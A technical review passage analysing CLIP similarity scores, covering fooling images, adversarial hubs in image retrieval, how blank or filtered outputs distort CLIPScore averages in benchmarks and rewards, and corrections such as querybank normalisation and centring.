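Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to the limit in *FoCLIP*. They started from a picture of sunflowers and maximised its average score, with penalties for uneven scores and for pixel values outside a set range. With their best settings, the image scored nearly 0.66 on average over the ten artwork titles. If those titles are as similar to each other as MS-COCO captions are, the limit for ten captions is about 0.75.

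The projected image looks like the picture it started from, but their embeddings have a cosine of only 0.29. Unrelated MS-COCO photographs average 0.47, although that figure may come from a different CLIP model. The fooling images are therefore not simply very convincing photographs. The features that raise the score are also spread over the whole picture. Freiberger and colleagues blurred the artwork images one square at a time, with each square covering about a twentieth of the area, and the score usually fell by 0.1 to 0.2 wherever the square was. Even after a drop of 0.2, the gradient-descent image would score about 0.34, slightly above the best painting.

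Removing colour lowers the scores of the fooling images more than those of real ones. When Chen and colleagues converted their images to greyscale, the scores fell by 63.2 percent on average, compared with 8.5 percent for the originals. They suspect that CLIP relies too much on colour, but in that case the originals' scores should have fallen more. A more likely reason is that the search finely adjusts the three colour channels relative to each other, and greyscale conversion merges them.

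### Adversarial hubs

An attacker who wants an image to appear in many searches can optimise its embedding towards the text centroid. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) uses this method and calls the resulting images adversarial hubs. The attacker can start from any picture, such as an advertisement, so these images are not degenerate. They show how highly an image can score by moving closer to the centroid.

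Zhang and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 100 random captions and altered a picture to bring its embedding as close as possible to that average. They allowed each colour value to change by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. They then added the picture to a library of 5,000 MS-COCO images and searched the library with 25,000 captions.

In searches using ImageBind, a model that builds on OpenCLIP and also handles sound and other inputs, the altered picture came first 85.1 percent of the time on average. In one comparison, it came first 21,136 times, compared with 102 times for the most successful natural hub. In searches using OpenCLIP, it came first 84.4 percent of the time with a ViT model and 97.6 percent with a ResNet.

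The damage was mostly at the top of the results. With ImageBind, the right image came first in 10.9 percent of searches, down from 48.4 percent. It still appeared in the top ten in 79.8 percent of searches, down from 81.0 percent, because a single hub takes only one place. An attacker could fill the first page by adding ten hubs.

The attack works because the altered picture matches a typical caption better than the right image does. In ImageBind, the altered picture has an average cosine of 0.392 with the individual captions, while the right images average 0.311 with their own captions. The altered picture doesn't reach the centroid, which averages 0.454 with the same captions.

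Optimising the image towards the single most central caption, instead of the captions' average, worked much less well, and the image came first in 11.8 percent of searches. The target is a direction that the captions share, not the meaning of any one of them. That direction also depends on the kind of caption. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the centroid from descriptions of videos, the hub still came first in 35.8 percent of MS-COCO searches. When they used text queries from a collection of bird photographs instead, it came first in only 4.8 percent.

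Hubs are nearly as specific to one model as SPOOK's canvases. Zhang and colleagues optimised hubs on three models and tested them on a fourth. The hubs ranked first in about 76 percent of searches when the fourth model was ImageBind or OpenCLIP's ViT, because these two share much of their design and the hubs tested on one had been optimised partly on the other. For the remaining two models, the rate was 0.2 percent or less. A black-box search with 100,000 queries to the target model raised the rate to at most 5 percent.

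Image processing is a weaker defence here than the SPOOK results suggest. When Zhang and colleagues applied JPEG compression, blurring, colour changes, flips and similar processing during the search, the hub still came first in 24.6 percent of ImageBind searches. An attacker who expects such processing can prepare for it.

Querybank normalisation, a correction for natural hubs, stopped the general attack but not a narrower one. It lowers the score of an image that ranks highly for many typical queries, and it cut the share of queries for which the general hub ranked first from 85.1 percent to zero. Zhang and colleagues also made hubs for clusters of related captions, such as those about outdoor adventures. These hubs ranked first for every caption in their cluster without the correction, and for 95.3 percent with it. The correction has little effect on them because they rarely appear in other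 searches.

### Whether the modality gap is the cause

Freiberger and colleagues argue that the modality gap makes CLIP vulnerable. The gap keeps natural photographs from scoring well above 0.3, the typical score for a matching photograph, but an optimised image can score well above that because it doesn't need to resemble a photograph.

To test this, they moved the two regions towards each other with the same kind of shift that Sato and colleagues used. They chose a strength of λ = 0.25 because it largely preserved CLIP's accuracy. The share of photographs that the gradient-descent image outscored fell from 99.92 to 3.2 percent, and the shares for the black-box and projected images fell below 2 percent.

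Their paper uses symbols inconsistently, which affects the direction of the shift. The score formula uses f for texts and g for images, but the shift formula uses f̄ for the image centroid and ḡ for the text centroid. Using the first convention in the second formula would push the regions apart, but the paper's wording makes clear that the aim was to bring them together.

A rough calculation supports that reading but also shows why the result is less conclusive than it looks. The calculation uses the MS-COCO centroids, a typical caption and a typical photograph that scores 0.30 with that caption. It also uses a hypothetical fooling image that averages 0.40 with captions and 0.25 with photographs.

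| Image | Original score | Regions moved together | Regions moved apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching photograph | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Fooling image | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

Moving the regions together puts the photograph ahead, as in the experiment, while moving them apart increases the fooling image's lead. Moving them together raises the scores of images on the photographs' side of the gap and lowers the scores of those on the texts' side. An image optimised for the original score has moved towards the texts, so it scores below the photograph after the change. This would happen even if the gap were unrelated to how easily a search can find such images.

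The same reasoning explains how the shift can counter fooling images with little harm to ordinary searches. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* argues that the gap is roughly perpendicular to the differences among photographs and to those among texts. If so, a shift along the gap changes the scores of all photographs by about the same amount and preserves their ranking. An optimised image can differ from photographs along the gap, so its score can change by a different amount.

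That paper also found that closing the gap made CLIP's choices more stable under random noise and rounding in the embeddings. But fooling images come from a search for the most damaging change, so stability under random noise doesn't imply resistance to them.

A fairer test is to search again after the shift. When Freiberger and colleagues did so, images found by gradient descent outscored 63.2 percent of the photographs, compared with 38.64 percent for black-box search and 44.64 percent for projected gradient descent. The shift considerably weakened the attack but didn't eliminate it. Since λ = 0.25 moves each region a quarter of the way, about half of the gap remained, and it's unclear whether closing the rest would have weakened the attack further. Running the same searches on models trained to have a small gap, such as Mager and colleagues' fine-tuned version of CLIP, would avoid this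 problem.

The gap between images and texts can't be a necessary cause of fooling images with a single target. DINOv3 has no text encoder, and therefore no such gap, yet a few hundred specks are usually enough to make its target rank first. The classifiers in *SPOOF* don't compare images with texts either. Like CLIP, these models have an encoder that responds strongly to patterns that never occur in photographs.

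The gap probably matters more when one image has to beat the right photographs for many captions. In ImageBind, an image can average a similarity of at most 0.454 with the captions. If matching pairs scored 0.6 instead of 0.311, even an image exactly at the centroid would lose most searches. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they used images as queries, which removed the gap. With OpenCLIP's ViT, the hub came first in only 4.1 percent of these searches, though it reached the top ten in 90.7 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the library contained only 200 bird photographs, which made the top ten much easier to reach.

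Both kinds of attack can work without a positive baseline score. Random pairs of images and texts average only 0.014 in ImageBind, and DINOv3 gives the white canvas a score just below zero, but optimised images fool both models.

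## What blank and failed images do to metrics, benchmarks, filters and rewards

Image generators sometimes return a blank image. A safety filter may replace the output with a black square, or generated drawing code may run without drawing anything. An evaluation that averages CLIP scores gives such an image partial credit. The amount depends on how the evaluation converts cosine similarity into a score.

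### From cosine to CLIPScore

For an image embedding v and a caption embedding c, Hessel and colleagues define CLIPScore as

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\times\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

The multiplier stretches the usual cosines over a range of roughly 0 to 1, which makes the numbers easier to read and doesn't affect rankings. Hessel and colleagues intended it only for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The floor at zero is there because a companion metric, RefCLIPScore, takes the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the caption's similarity to captions written by people, and that mean is undefined for negative values.

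Evaluations of image generators often multiply the cosine by 100 instead. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) does this, again with a floor at zero, and describes the result as a score from 0 to 100. eval-learn multiplies by the model's logit scale, which gives nearly the same result.

CLIPScore ranges from 0 to 2.5, since a cosine of 1 would give 2.5. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives this range, but *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives it as 0 to 1. Freiberger and colleagues' noise-like fooling image, with cosines of about 0.54, would get a CLIPScore of about 1.35.

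The table converts the averages that Gupta and colleagues measured with OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16.

| Image | CLIPScore, ImageNet prompts | CLIPScore, Flickr30k captions | 100 × cosine, ImageNet | 100 × cosine, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White canvas | 0.44 | 0.44 | 17.6 | 17.7 |
| Black canvas | 0.47 | 0.46 | 18.9 | 18.2 |
| Dense noise | 0.39 | 0.25 | 15.6 | 9.9 |
| Matching photograph | 0.67 | 0.85 | 26.7 | 34.0 |
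| Optimised white canvas | 0.83 | 0.88 | 33.1 | 35.1 |

The floor at zero changes none of these numbers. The white canvas scores about 0.5 with OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, which has the same patch size as the model CLIPScore was designed for.

Hessel and colleagues built CLIPScore to compare captions for the same image. The part of an image's score that stays the same across captions does little harm in that use. But an evaluation of image generators compares different images for the same prompts, as in Paint.wtf, so differences in that part count in full.

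### What failures do to an average

Suppose that a generator's pictures score as well as the matching photographs in the ImageNet test, except that one in ten comes out white. The mean cosine is then

$$0.9\times0.2668+0.1\times0.1763=0.258$$

instead of 0.267. This is a fall of 3.4 percent, or 0.9 points on the 100-point scale. If each failure scored zero, the mean would fall by 10 percent. The average therefore registers only about a third of the loss, or about half with the Flickr30k captions, where good pictures score higher.

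The result also depends on how the evaluation handles failures. The table shows the mean score (100 times the cosine) when 10 percent of the outputs fail.

| Treatment of the failures | ImageNet prompts | Flickr30k captions |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 26.7 | 34.0 |
| White pictures, scored like any other | 25.8 | 32.3 |
| Black pictures, scored like any other | 25.9 | 32.4 |
| Left out of the average | 26.7 | 34.0 |
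| Scored as zero | 24.0 | 30.6 |

Leaving failed images out of a generator's average hides them completely, and can even raise the average if the failures fall mostly on difficult prompts. eval-learn gives no score to an image file that fails to load, but it reports the number of images scored next to the number attempted, so users can see the gap. A black image that loads normally counts as both attempted and scored, so it doesn't add to that gap.

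Even a change of less than one point is large compared with the differences that papers report. *PromptSafe* (2025), which presents a method for preventing unsafe images, lists CLIP scores on harmless prompts for nine systems, ranging from 24.64 to 26.56. The top score evidently belongs to the unprotected generator, since *PromptSafe* ranks its own method first among the defences with 26.30, followed by another with 26.27.

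If a black picture scored 18.9 in this test too, the unprotected generator could return black pictures for 10 percent of the prompts and still average 25.8, ahead of five of the eight defences. Four extra black pictures per thousand would lower a defence's average by about 0.03 points, which is the gap between the top two defences.

Chance also produces differences of this size. eval-learn uses 300 prompts by default. If the scores of individual pictures had a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of 300 would have a standard error of about 0.17, which is also how much the average would change if about 2 percent of the pictures were black. A low failure rate could therefore easily go unnoticed.

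In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that CLIPScore also hides less drastic failures. They used harmless prompts to test image generators that had been altered to suppress harmful pictures. One alteration, called DES, lowered CLIPScore from 26.5 to 25.5 and slightly improved FID, which measures how closely a set of generated pictures resembles a set of real ones.

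They then used TIFA, which checks whether the objects, counts, attributes and relations in the prompt appear in the picture. The TIFA score fell 6.2 percent, from 76.3 to 71.6, and it fell 13 percent for prompts about food. In some examples, the altered model's picture had a higher CLIPScore even though it showed the wrong number of vases or left out a bird's yellow beak.

The drop from 26.5 to 25.5 looks small partly because readers may treat the scale as if it started at zero. If a black picture scores about 19, the useful range runs from 19 to 26.5, and a loss of one point is 13 percent of it. On this reading, CLIPScore did register the damage. The average still couldn't show what went wrong, because an unaltered generator that returned a black picture for 13 percent of the prompts would also lose one point.

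### Black pictures from safety filters

*Semi-Truths* (2024), a collection of AI-altered images for testing detectors, reports that its image generators sometimes returned all-black pictures when a prompt was complex or seemed harmful. Its pipeline removes these pictures in a separate step. It also uses CLIP to check quality, keeping a picture only if its similarity to the original lies between the 20th and 80th percentiles and the change in the picture fits the change in the caption.

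The filter can also block harmless requests. *Attention Shift* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion's safety filter returned black pictures for various safe prompts, including one for a black and white icon of a muscular statue.

Black pictures are a documented problem, but apparently no one has published a measurement of how much they change a generator's average CLIP score. The size of the distortion is therefore an estimate based on the arithmetic above.

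A blank picture can also benefit from a low CLIP score. *Attention Shift* compares each picture with the original unsafe prompt and treats a lower score as better, because the picture should no longer show what the prompt asked for. A black picture would score about 19, while a safe picture that kept the prompt's harmless parts might score 22 or 23, so a method that blacked out everything could appear to work better than one that removed only the harmful content.

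*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) presents HEIM, a benchmark that covers 26 image generators and uses CLIPScore as one of its measures of how well pictures match prompts. HEIM counts refusals separately, under toxicity, by recording how often Stable Diffusion models black out a picture and how often the DALL-E 2 service rejects a prompt.

These two kinds of refusal would affect an average differently, because CLIP can score a black picture but a rejected prompt produces no image. If an evaluation scored every picture it received, blacking out 10 percent of a model's outputs would lower its average by about a point, while rejecting the same prompts would not lower it.

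HEIM also uses changes in CLIPScore to measure fairness and robustness. For example, it rewrites captions in African American dialect or adds spelling mistakes, then compares the scores with those for the original captions. A safety filter could distort this comparison. If it blacked out an extra 5 percent of the pictures for one version of the captions, the average score for that version would fall by 0.4 to 0.8 points, even if the model handled both versions equally well. Lee and colleagues do not report such a distortion.

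### Blank renderings and ASCII art

In some tasks, a language model writes code that draws a web page, a chart or a vector image, and an evaluation can render the code and use CLIP to compare the result with a reference picture. Code that runs but draws nothing would usually produce a white image, and in Gupta and colleagues' tests the white canvas scored higher against photographs than against text.

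Charts and web pages often have large white areas, so a blank rendering might score higher against them than against photographs. White backgrounds could also raise the similarity between two drawings of different things. The size of both effects would depend on the model and the references. Scoring one blank page against every reference in a benchmark would measure the first effect.

ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters, provides some evidence on sparse images. For *ASCIIBench*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 5,135 pieces in 752 classes and asked three GPT models to draw five new ones for each class. They rendered the text as images and tested whether CLIP similarity was higher between two drawings from the same class than between two from different classes.

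CLIP barely distinguished same-class pairs from different-class pairs. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen same-class pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-class pair, was about 0.55, and guessing gives 0.5. Further training on ASCII art brought only modest gains.

Luo and colleagues give two explanations for this that don't fit together well. They say in one passage that the bottleneck is the quality of the generated drawings, not CLIP, and in another that the main problem is CLIP's limited capacity to represent ASCII art. Both passages cite the rise in ROC-AUC to 0.83 when they kept only classes whose drawings had high average similarity. But ROC-AUC is computed from the same similarities they used to select the classes. Keeping classes whose drawings score highly with each other raises the scores of same-class pairs, so some improvement would be almost automatic.

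Other models can recognise ASCII art from a picture. Luo and colleagues showed GPT-5-mini rendered pieces from the collection with four possible labels, and its accuracy averaged 84 percent across classes. The pictures drawn by people therefore contain enough information to identify their subjects. Repeating the CLIP test on only those pictures would help show whether the problem is the drawings or the measure.

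*ASCIIBench* doesn't include a blank image, so it doesn't show that empty backgrounds cause the poor separation. A blank rendering would be a useful control, particularly because one of the filters removes drawings with an average similarity below 0.3. In Gupta and colleagues' model, the white canvas's similarity to ImageNet photographs is slightly above 0.3, so it might well pass that filter.

### Filtering by a fixed threshold

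A data filter can use CLIP to remove badly matched web image-caption pairs. If it keeps only pairs with a cosine of at least 0.28, it would reject nearly all of the ordinary white, black and noise images in Gupta and colleagues' tests, which average below 0.21 in every case. A blank image could still pass with a caption that describes it, such as "plain white background", but that would be a correct match.

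Data that had already passed through such a filter would contain few placeholders with unrelated captions. If a model trained on that data still had a positive baseline, the conjecture that placeholder images on websites cause CLIP's positive baseline would not explain it.

Optimised white canvases pass the filter easily on average, while most of those that started out black would fail.

Many real photographs do worse under the filter than the optimised canvases. Gupta and colleagues averaged the scores of ImageNet photographs within each category, and the median of these averages is 0.272. In more than half of the categories, then, the average correctly labelled photograph would fail at a threshold of 0.28. The Flickr30k photographs, which have fuller captions, score much higher, with a median of 0.341. A fixed threshold therefore selects for detailed captions as well as correct ones.

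The optimised canvases pass the filter only if it scores the exact pixels that the search produced. Compression, resizing or cropping lowers their average score to between 0.19 and 0.23, well below the threshold. A filter applied after compression would therefore exclude most of them.

Lowering the threshold to keep more real photographs can also let the white canvas through, depending on the model. At a threshold of 0.20, the canvas's average score is too low to pass with OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, but with ViT-B/32 it would pass for more than half of the ImageNet prompts.

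### CLIP as a reward

A filter only selects among existing images, but a reward changes what a system produces. In reinforcement learning and related methods, a program adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores, so it may learn to produce anything that scores too highly. Hessel and colleagues suggested CLIPScore as a reward for training programs that write captions. The images are fixed in that setting, so the danger comes from strange text rather than blank images.

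For an image generator that already works well, a blank picture is a poor target because it scores clearly lower than a good one. But a program learning to draw from scratch might lower its reward with its first random marks, since random dots lower a white canvas's score. SPOOK avoids this by testing one change at a time, but a program that made hundreds of marks before each score might learn to leave the canvas empty. This is a prediction from the scores, not a documented case.

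In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues documented a collapse. They used 32,000 prompts to adjust Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, a fast image generator, to maximise various rewards directly, then tested the results with GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures contain the right objects, numbers, colours and positions.

| GenEval test | Original generator | After optimising raw CLIP score | After optimising ImageReward |
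|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Counting | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| Colours | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Mean of all six tests | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.70 |

ImageReward is a scoring model trained on people's choices between pictures. It and two similar models, HPS v2 and PickScore, caused no such collapse.

The collapsed generator probably didn't produce blank pictures. Ba and colleagues' measure of visual information, based on JPEG compression, fell by only about 11 percent, from 313 to 280. Blank pictures would have scored far lower because they contain almost nothing to compress, and FLUX.1-dev, a generator that works normally, scored 271. The optimiser may have found detailed patterns that score highly without showing the right objects, as Freiberger and colleagues' searches did. But the main results don't include the collapsed generator's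 CLIP score, so we can't tell whether training had raised the reward or become unstable.

Ba and colleagues mainly argue that CLIP scores can be too low for good pictures. They generated pictures from simple prompts and from versions of those prompts that a language model had expanded with more detail. The pictures from the expanded prompts had a higher aesthetic score, 6.78 instead of 6.56, but their CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326. If a black picture scores about 0.18 in their model, replacing 9 percent of the simpler pictures with black ones would lower the average CLIP score by about as much.

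They explain the penalty by dividing the information in a picture v into a part shared with the text t, written I(v;t), and a remainder that the text doesn't mention, I(v|t). They approximate the CLIP score as

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t)\approx\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\bigl(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\bigr)}}$$

Suppose the prompt contains 1 unit of information. A plain picture that shares 0.9 units with it and adds 1 unit of its own scores 0.65. A more detailed picture that shares 0.95 units and adds 2 of its own scores 0.55, although it shows more of what the prompt asked for.

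This formula is consistent with the lower scores for detailed pictures, but it can't account for the baseline, since real noise and blank images score well above zero. The formula gives zero for a picture that has content but shares none of it with the text, and it divides zero by zero for a completely empty picture. It has no term for the direction that all the texts share.

The evidence that people prefer the richer pictures is weaker than it looks. Ba and colleagues tested whether CLIP chose the better of two pictures. CLIP agreed with people's recorded choices in 64 percent of cases. In a second comparison, between people's earlier favourite and a picture from the expanded prompt, CLIP chose the expanded-prompt picture in only 53 percent of cases, close to guessing. But Ba and colleagues had assumed that the expanded-prompt picture was the better one.

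Their remedy first divides the CLIP score by a threshold θ and caps the result at 1, so a picture gains no extra reward from scoring above θ. They then train a new version of CLIP with these values as labels, giving the detailed pictures the maximum label and unrelated prompts a label of zero. Optimising the generator with this model raised the generator's mean GenEval score slightly, to 0.71.

The labels still include some of the baseline. If θ were 0.3, a white picture in the training data would get a label of about 0.6 with the prompt it was generated from and zero with every other prompt. Training on many failed pictures could therefore teach the new model that an empty picture partially matches its own prompt.

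Another remedy is to subtract the score for a neutral baseline prompt, such as "a picture". If t is the embedding of the goal and b that of the baseline prompt, the reward for image v becomes

$$v\cdot t-v\cdot b=v\cdot(t-b)$$

The part of v's score that is the same for every text appears in both terms and cancels, so a blank image no longer gets a higher score just because its embedding points towards texts in general. But a search like SPOOK can still look for an image that scores highly on the difference.

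Neither remedy makes CLIP sensitive to everything people notice. Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, studied 953 AI-generated paintings alongside human-made ones and found that CLIP was poor at detecting visual defects in the generated ones. They suggest that CLIP is probably of little help in guiding a generator towards an artistic style, and may even be harmful. If a reward barely changes when a hand is distorted, training a generator on that reward will do little to correct the distortion.

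### Why people still use it

CLIP scores were still in regular use in 2026, at least in some fields. Yousaf and colleagues list 12 methods for making image generators safer, and CLIPScore was reported for 11 of them. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* describes it among its metrics for captions of traffic scenes. These examples don't show how common it is overall.

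The best argument for CLIPScore is that it agrees with people about captions. Hessel and colleagues tested it against about 17,000 expert ratings of captions for photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.512. SPICE, an older metric that needs several reference captions written by people, scored 0.449. They also tested CLIPScore on 250 private photographs that had never been online, each with two machine-written captions. In 86 percent of cases, it chose the caption that most people preferred, while people agreed with each other in 93 percent.

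Another of their tests also supports the view that the baseline is harmless in this setting. They shuffled the images in a set of clip-art scenes, so that CLIPScore compared each pair of captions against an unrelated picture, and its accuracy was 53 percent. An irrelevant picture may give both captions a positive score, but it provides little basis for choosing between them.

CLIPScore also takes little compute and needs no reference captions. Hessel and colleagues could score about 4,000 pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. They recommend reporting CLIPScore alongside a metric that uses references. The eval-learn documentation similarly advises users who remove a concept from a generator to pair the CLIP score with a direct test of whether the concept is gone.

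Some researchers try to make CLIPScore more informative instead of abandoning it. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* works on calibrating the uncertainty of CLIPScore's estimates, and *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) examines how well the metric works for captions in several languages.

Most of this evidence comes from captions and doesn't apply directly to generated images. Hessel and colleagues' main tests used real photographs, which are never failed outputs. For image generators, Lee and colleagues found that automated metrics generally correlated weakly with human ratings, especially for realism and beauty. A defender could reply that CLIPScore was never meant to measure either, and that a constant baseline doesn't change how two generators rank if neither ever returns a blank image. This is reasonable when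 the failure rate is known to be close to zero, which the average CLIP score alone can't confirm.

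## Corrections and checks, and where each fails

### Reporting a baseline

The remedy that takes the least work is to leave the metric unchanged and add reference scores. Benchmark developers can score a white canvas, a black canvas, a noise image and a set of mismatched images with the same model and prompts as the real pictures, and publish the results next to the main average. The mismatched scores take almost no extra work. Scoring 1,000 pictures against their 1,000 prompts already requires encoding each picture and prompt once, and the same embeddings give 999,000 mismatched pairs.

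With these references, a reader can place an average s on a scale from blank to matching:

$$\frac{s-s_{\text{blank}}}{s_{\text{match}}-s_{\text{blank}}}$$

If one in ten of a generator's otherwise good images is white, the raw average CLIP similarity falls by only 3.4 percent with the ImageNet prompts. On the new scale, the average falls by 10 percent, from 1 to 0.90, which matches the share of white images.

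A generator whose pictures are all slightly worse can also score 0.90, so the benchmark still has to count failed outputs separately. That count should come from the pixels, the error log or the safety filter's flag, since failed pictures and poor ones can both have low CLIP scores.

A baseline covers only the kinds of input that somebody thought to include. For example, the score of a blank white canvas doesn't show that a few hundred edits can make the canvas score higher than photographs that match the text.

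### Subtracting an average score

A correction can also remove the part of an image's score that is the same for every prompt. The system scores the image with a bank of prompts unrelated to the query and subtracts the average. If v is the image's embedding, m the average embedding of the bank, and t = m + e the embedding of the query, the corrected score is

$$v\cdot t-v\cdot m=v\cdot(t-m)=v\cdot e$$

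The correction leaves only the part of the score specific to this prompt. It takes one extra dot product per image, because m is the same for all images. The bank can be fairly small. The noise image's scores with the ten artwork titles have a standard deviation of about 0.02, and with that much variation, 100 prompts would be enough to estimate an image's average score to within about 0.002.

The artwork scores from Freiberger and colleagues allow a small test of a correction that subtracts each image's average score. Each painting's average is taken over the nine titles of other works, and the noise image's average over all ten titles. Before the correction, the noise image scores higher than the wrong painting in 54 of 90 comparisons and lower in 21. After the correction, it scores higher in 44 and lower in 46. The published scores have only two decimals, so a few of these results could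 reverse with more precise scores.

About the best this correction can do is reduce how often a blank image outscores a mismatched picture to half the time. Both have corrected scores that average roughly zero, so the blank image ranks in the middle of the mismatched pictures instead of above most of them. It can still rank first among them when there are few, as the noise image does for *The Kiss*.

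The prompt bank also has to resemble the queries. The noise-like fooling image scores almost the same with all ten titles. If the other nine titles serve as the bank, its corrected scores are within 0.01 of zero, while the correct painting for each title still scores at least 0.13. If the bank contains only "Random noise image", the fooling image scores at least 0.30 after correction, and no painting scores more than 0.20.

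Even a good prompt bank fails on an image optimised for a single prompt. Most of the canvases that Gupta and colleagues edited already scored higher with their target prompt than with any other ImageNet prompt, and subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranking.

Subtracting a blank image's score with the same prompt looks similar but has a different effect. If w is the white canvas's embedding, the corrected score is v·t − w·t. For two images a and b competing for the prompt,

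$$(a\cdot t-w\cdot t)-(b\cdot t-w\cdot t)=a\cdot t-b\cdot t$$

Subtracting the white canvas's score from every image's score doesn't change their order. If the canvas outranked a bad drawing before the correction, it still does afterwards, with the canvas at zero and the drawing below zero.

This subtraction is more useful when a single threshold has to work for many prompts, since some prompts score highly with almost any image. It can also change which label scores highest for an image, though whether the new labels are better would need testing. After the subtraction, the white canvas scores exactly zero with every prompt, but a black canvas would still score about 0.013 on the ImageNet averages. Matching photographs would still score higher with the Flickr30k captions than with the ImageNet prompts, so the same corrected score can mean different things in the two sets.

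### Normalising for hubs

Image search has a more elaborate version of the same idea. Querybank normalisation, which *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* introduced, compares an image's score for the current query with its scores for a whole bank of queries. In its basic softmax form, the score of image r for query q becomes

$$\frac{e^{\beta\,q\cdot r}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\,q_j\cdot r}}$$

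where the q<sub>j</sub> are the queries in the bank and β is a chosen constant. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β doesn't change the order of the images, and gives

$$q\cdot r-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_j e^{\beta\,q_j\cdot r}$$

This method also subtracts a penalty from each image's score. When β is small, the penalty ranks images by their average score over a bank of queries. When β is large, it depends mostly on each image's highest score. The bank can consist of training captions, so the system doesn't need other users' queries in advance. DBNorm, the method in *Balance Act*, adds a second bank of items like those in the library.

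Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*, use only the k bank queries that score highest with the image. The penalty is

$$b(r)=\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}q_j\cdot r$$

where α sets its strength. A system can calculate b(r) once, store it as an extra number at the end of the image's embedding and add −1 to the end of every query. An ordinary dot product then subtracts the penalty automatically.

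The table shows how often the right image came first in their caption searches.

| Model and test set | No correction | DBNorm | Nearest-neighbour, bank from same dataset | Nearest-neighbour, bank from other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 58.8% | 65.3% | 64.6% | 63.7% |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.5% | 33.5% |
| SigLIP, Flickr30k | 74.6% | 76.0% | 76.5% | 76.1% |
| SigLIP, MS-COCO | 47.2% | 49.9% | 50.2% | 48.5% |

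On MS-COCO, the number of captions matched to CLIP's biggest hub fell from 162 to 48. The gains were smaller for models that were already good at retrieval, and a few fine-tuned versions of another model, BEiT-3, lost up to 0.3 points.

The choice of bank matters here too. With Flickr30k captions as the bank, CLIP kept less than half of its gain on MS-COCO. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) also found lower accuracy when the bank came from a different dataset, and attributed this to a biased estimate of which items are hubs. *Unified Multi-Dataset Training for TBPS* (2026), which covers finding people from written descriptions, draws its bank from the test queries themselves. A live search engine can't include queries that haven't arrived yet, though it could use past ones.

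A mismatched bank can still improve search results. When Chowdhury and colleagues used MS-COCO captions as the bank for a collection of photographs of people at work, the share of searches whose first result showed the right occupation rose from 56.5 to 69.6 percent.

Nearest-neighbour normalisation could still favour blank images. A photograph has some bank queries that describe it well, and their high scores increase its penalty. A blank image has no such queries, so its penalty is smaller. The table shows both corrections applied to the invented scores from the constructed example, with an assumed score of 0.28 for all of each photograph's closest bank queries and α = 0.75, one of the settings Chowdhury and colleagues used.

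| Image | Raw score | Minus average over the whole bank | Minus nearest-neighbour penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching photograph | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Photograph of something else | 0.12 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Blank image | 0.18 | 0 | 0.045 |

The nearest-neighbour penalty more than doubles the blank image's lead over the wrong photograph, from 0.06 to 0.135, and cuts its deficit against the right one from 0.10 to 0.025. Real blank images would do less well, because their scores vary somewhat between prompts, and the closest queries would score above their average and so increase the penalty. Chowdhury and colleagues tested only photographs, so anyone running a search engine that might contain blank images should check where they rank before and after the correction.

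Querybank normalisation also does little against the hubs that Zhang and colleagues aimed at clusters of related captions, even though their attack used no knowledge of the defence.

### Centring and whitening

Centring changes the embeddings instead of the scores. It subtracts the average image embedding μ from every image and the average text embedding m from every text:

$$(v-\mu)\cdot(t-m)=v\cdot t-v\cdot m-\mu\cdot t+\mu\cdot m$$

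The term v·m is the penalty used in the prompt-bank correction. For a given prompt, μ·t and μ·m are the same for every image, so centring ranks the images exactly as the prompt-bank correction does. Chowdhury and colleagues describe distribution normalisation, a method of this kind, as much faster but less accurate than querybank normalisation.

The ranking can change if the system then rescales the centred vectors to length 1. On the MS-COCO figures, a typical photograph's vector has a length of about 0.73 after centring, but the vector of an image that pointed exactly along the image centroid would have a length of 0.31. Rescaling would multiply the remaining differences between that image's scores for different prompts by about 3.2, compared with 1.4 for the photograph. If blank images lie near the centroid, which is uncertain, rescaling would exaggerate small, meaningless differences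 in their scores.

Whitening also equalizes the variance across directions. When Betser and colleagues whitened CLIP's image embeddings, the cosines between pairs of photographs fell from around 0.5 to around zero, and they varied less than after centring alone. This could make the similarity between two images easier to interpret, including when one of them is blank.

Whitening doesn't directly give a better image-text score. Betser and colleagues whiten image and text embeddings with separate matrices. Neither matrix is unique, because rotating the whitened vectors gives another valid result. Rotating all the image vectors together preserves their similarities to each other but changes their similarities to the texts. A system that compared whitened images with whitened texts would therefore need rotations that keep matching pairs aligned.

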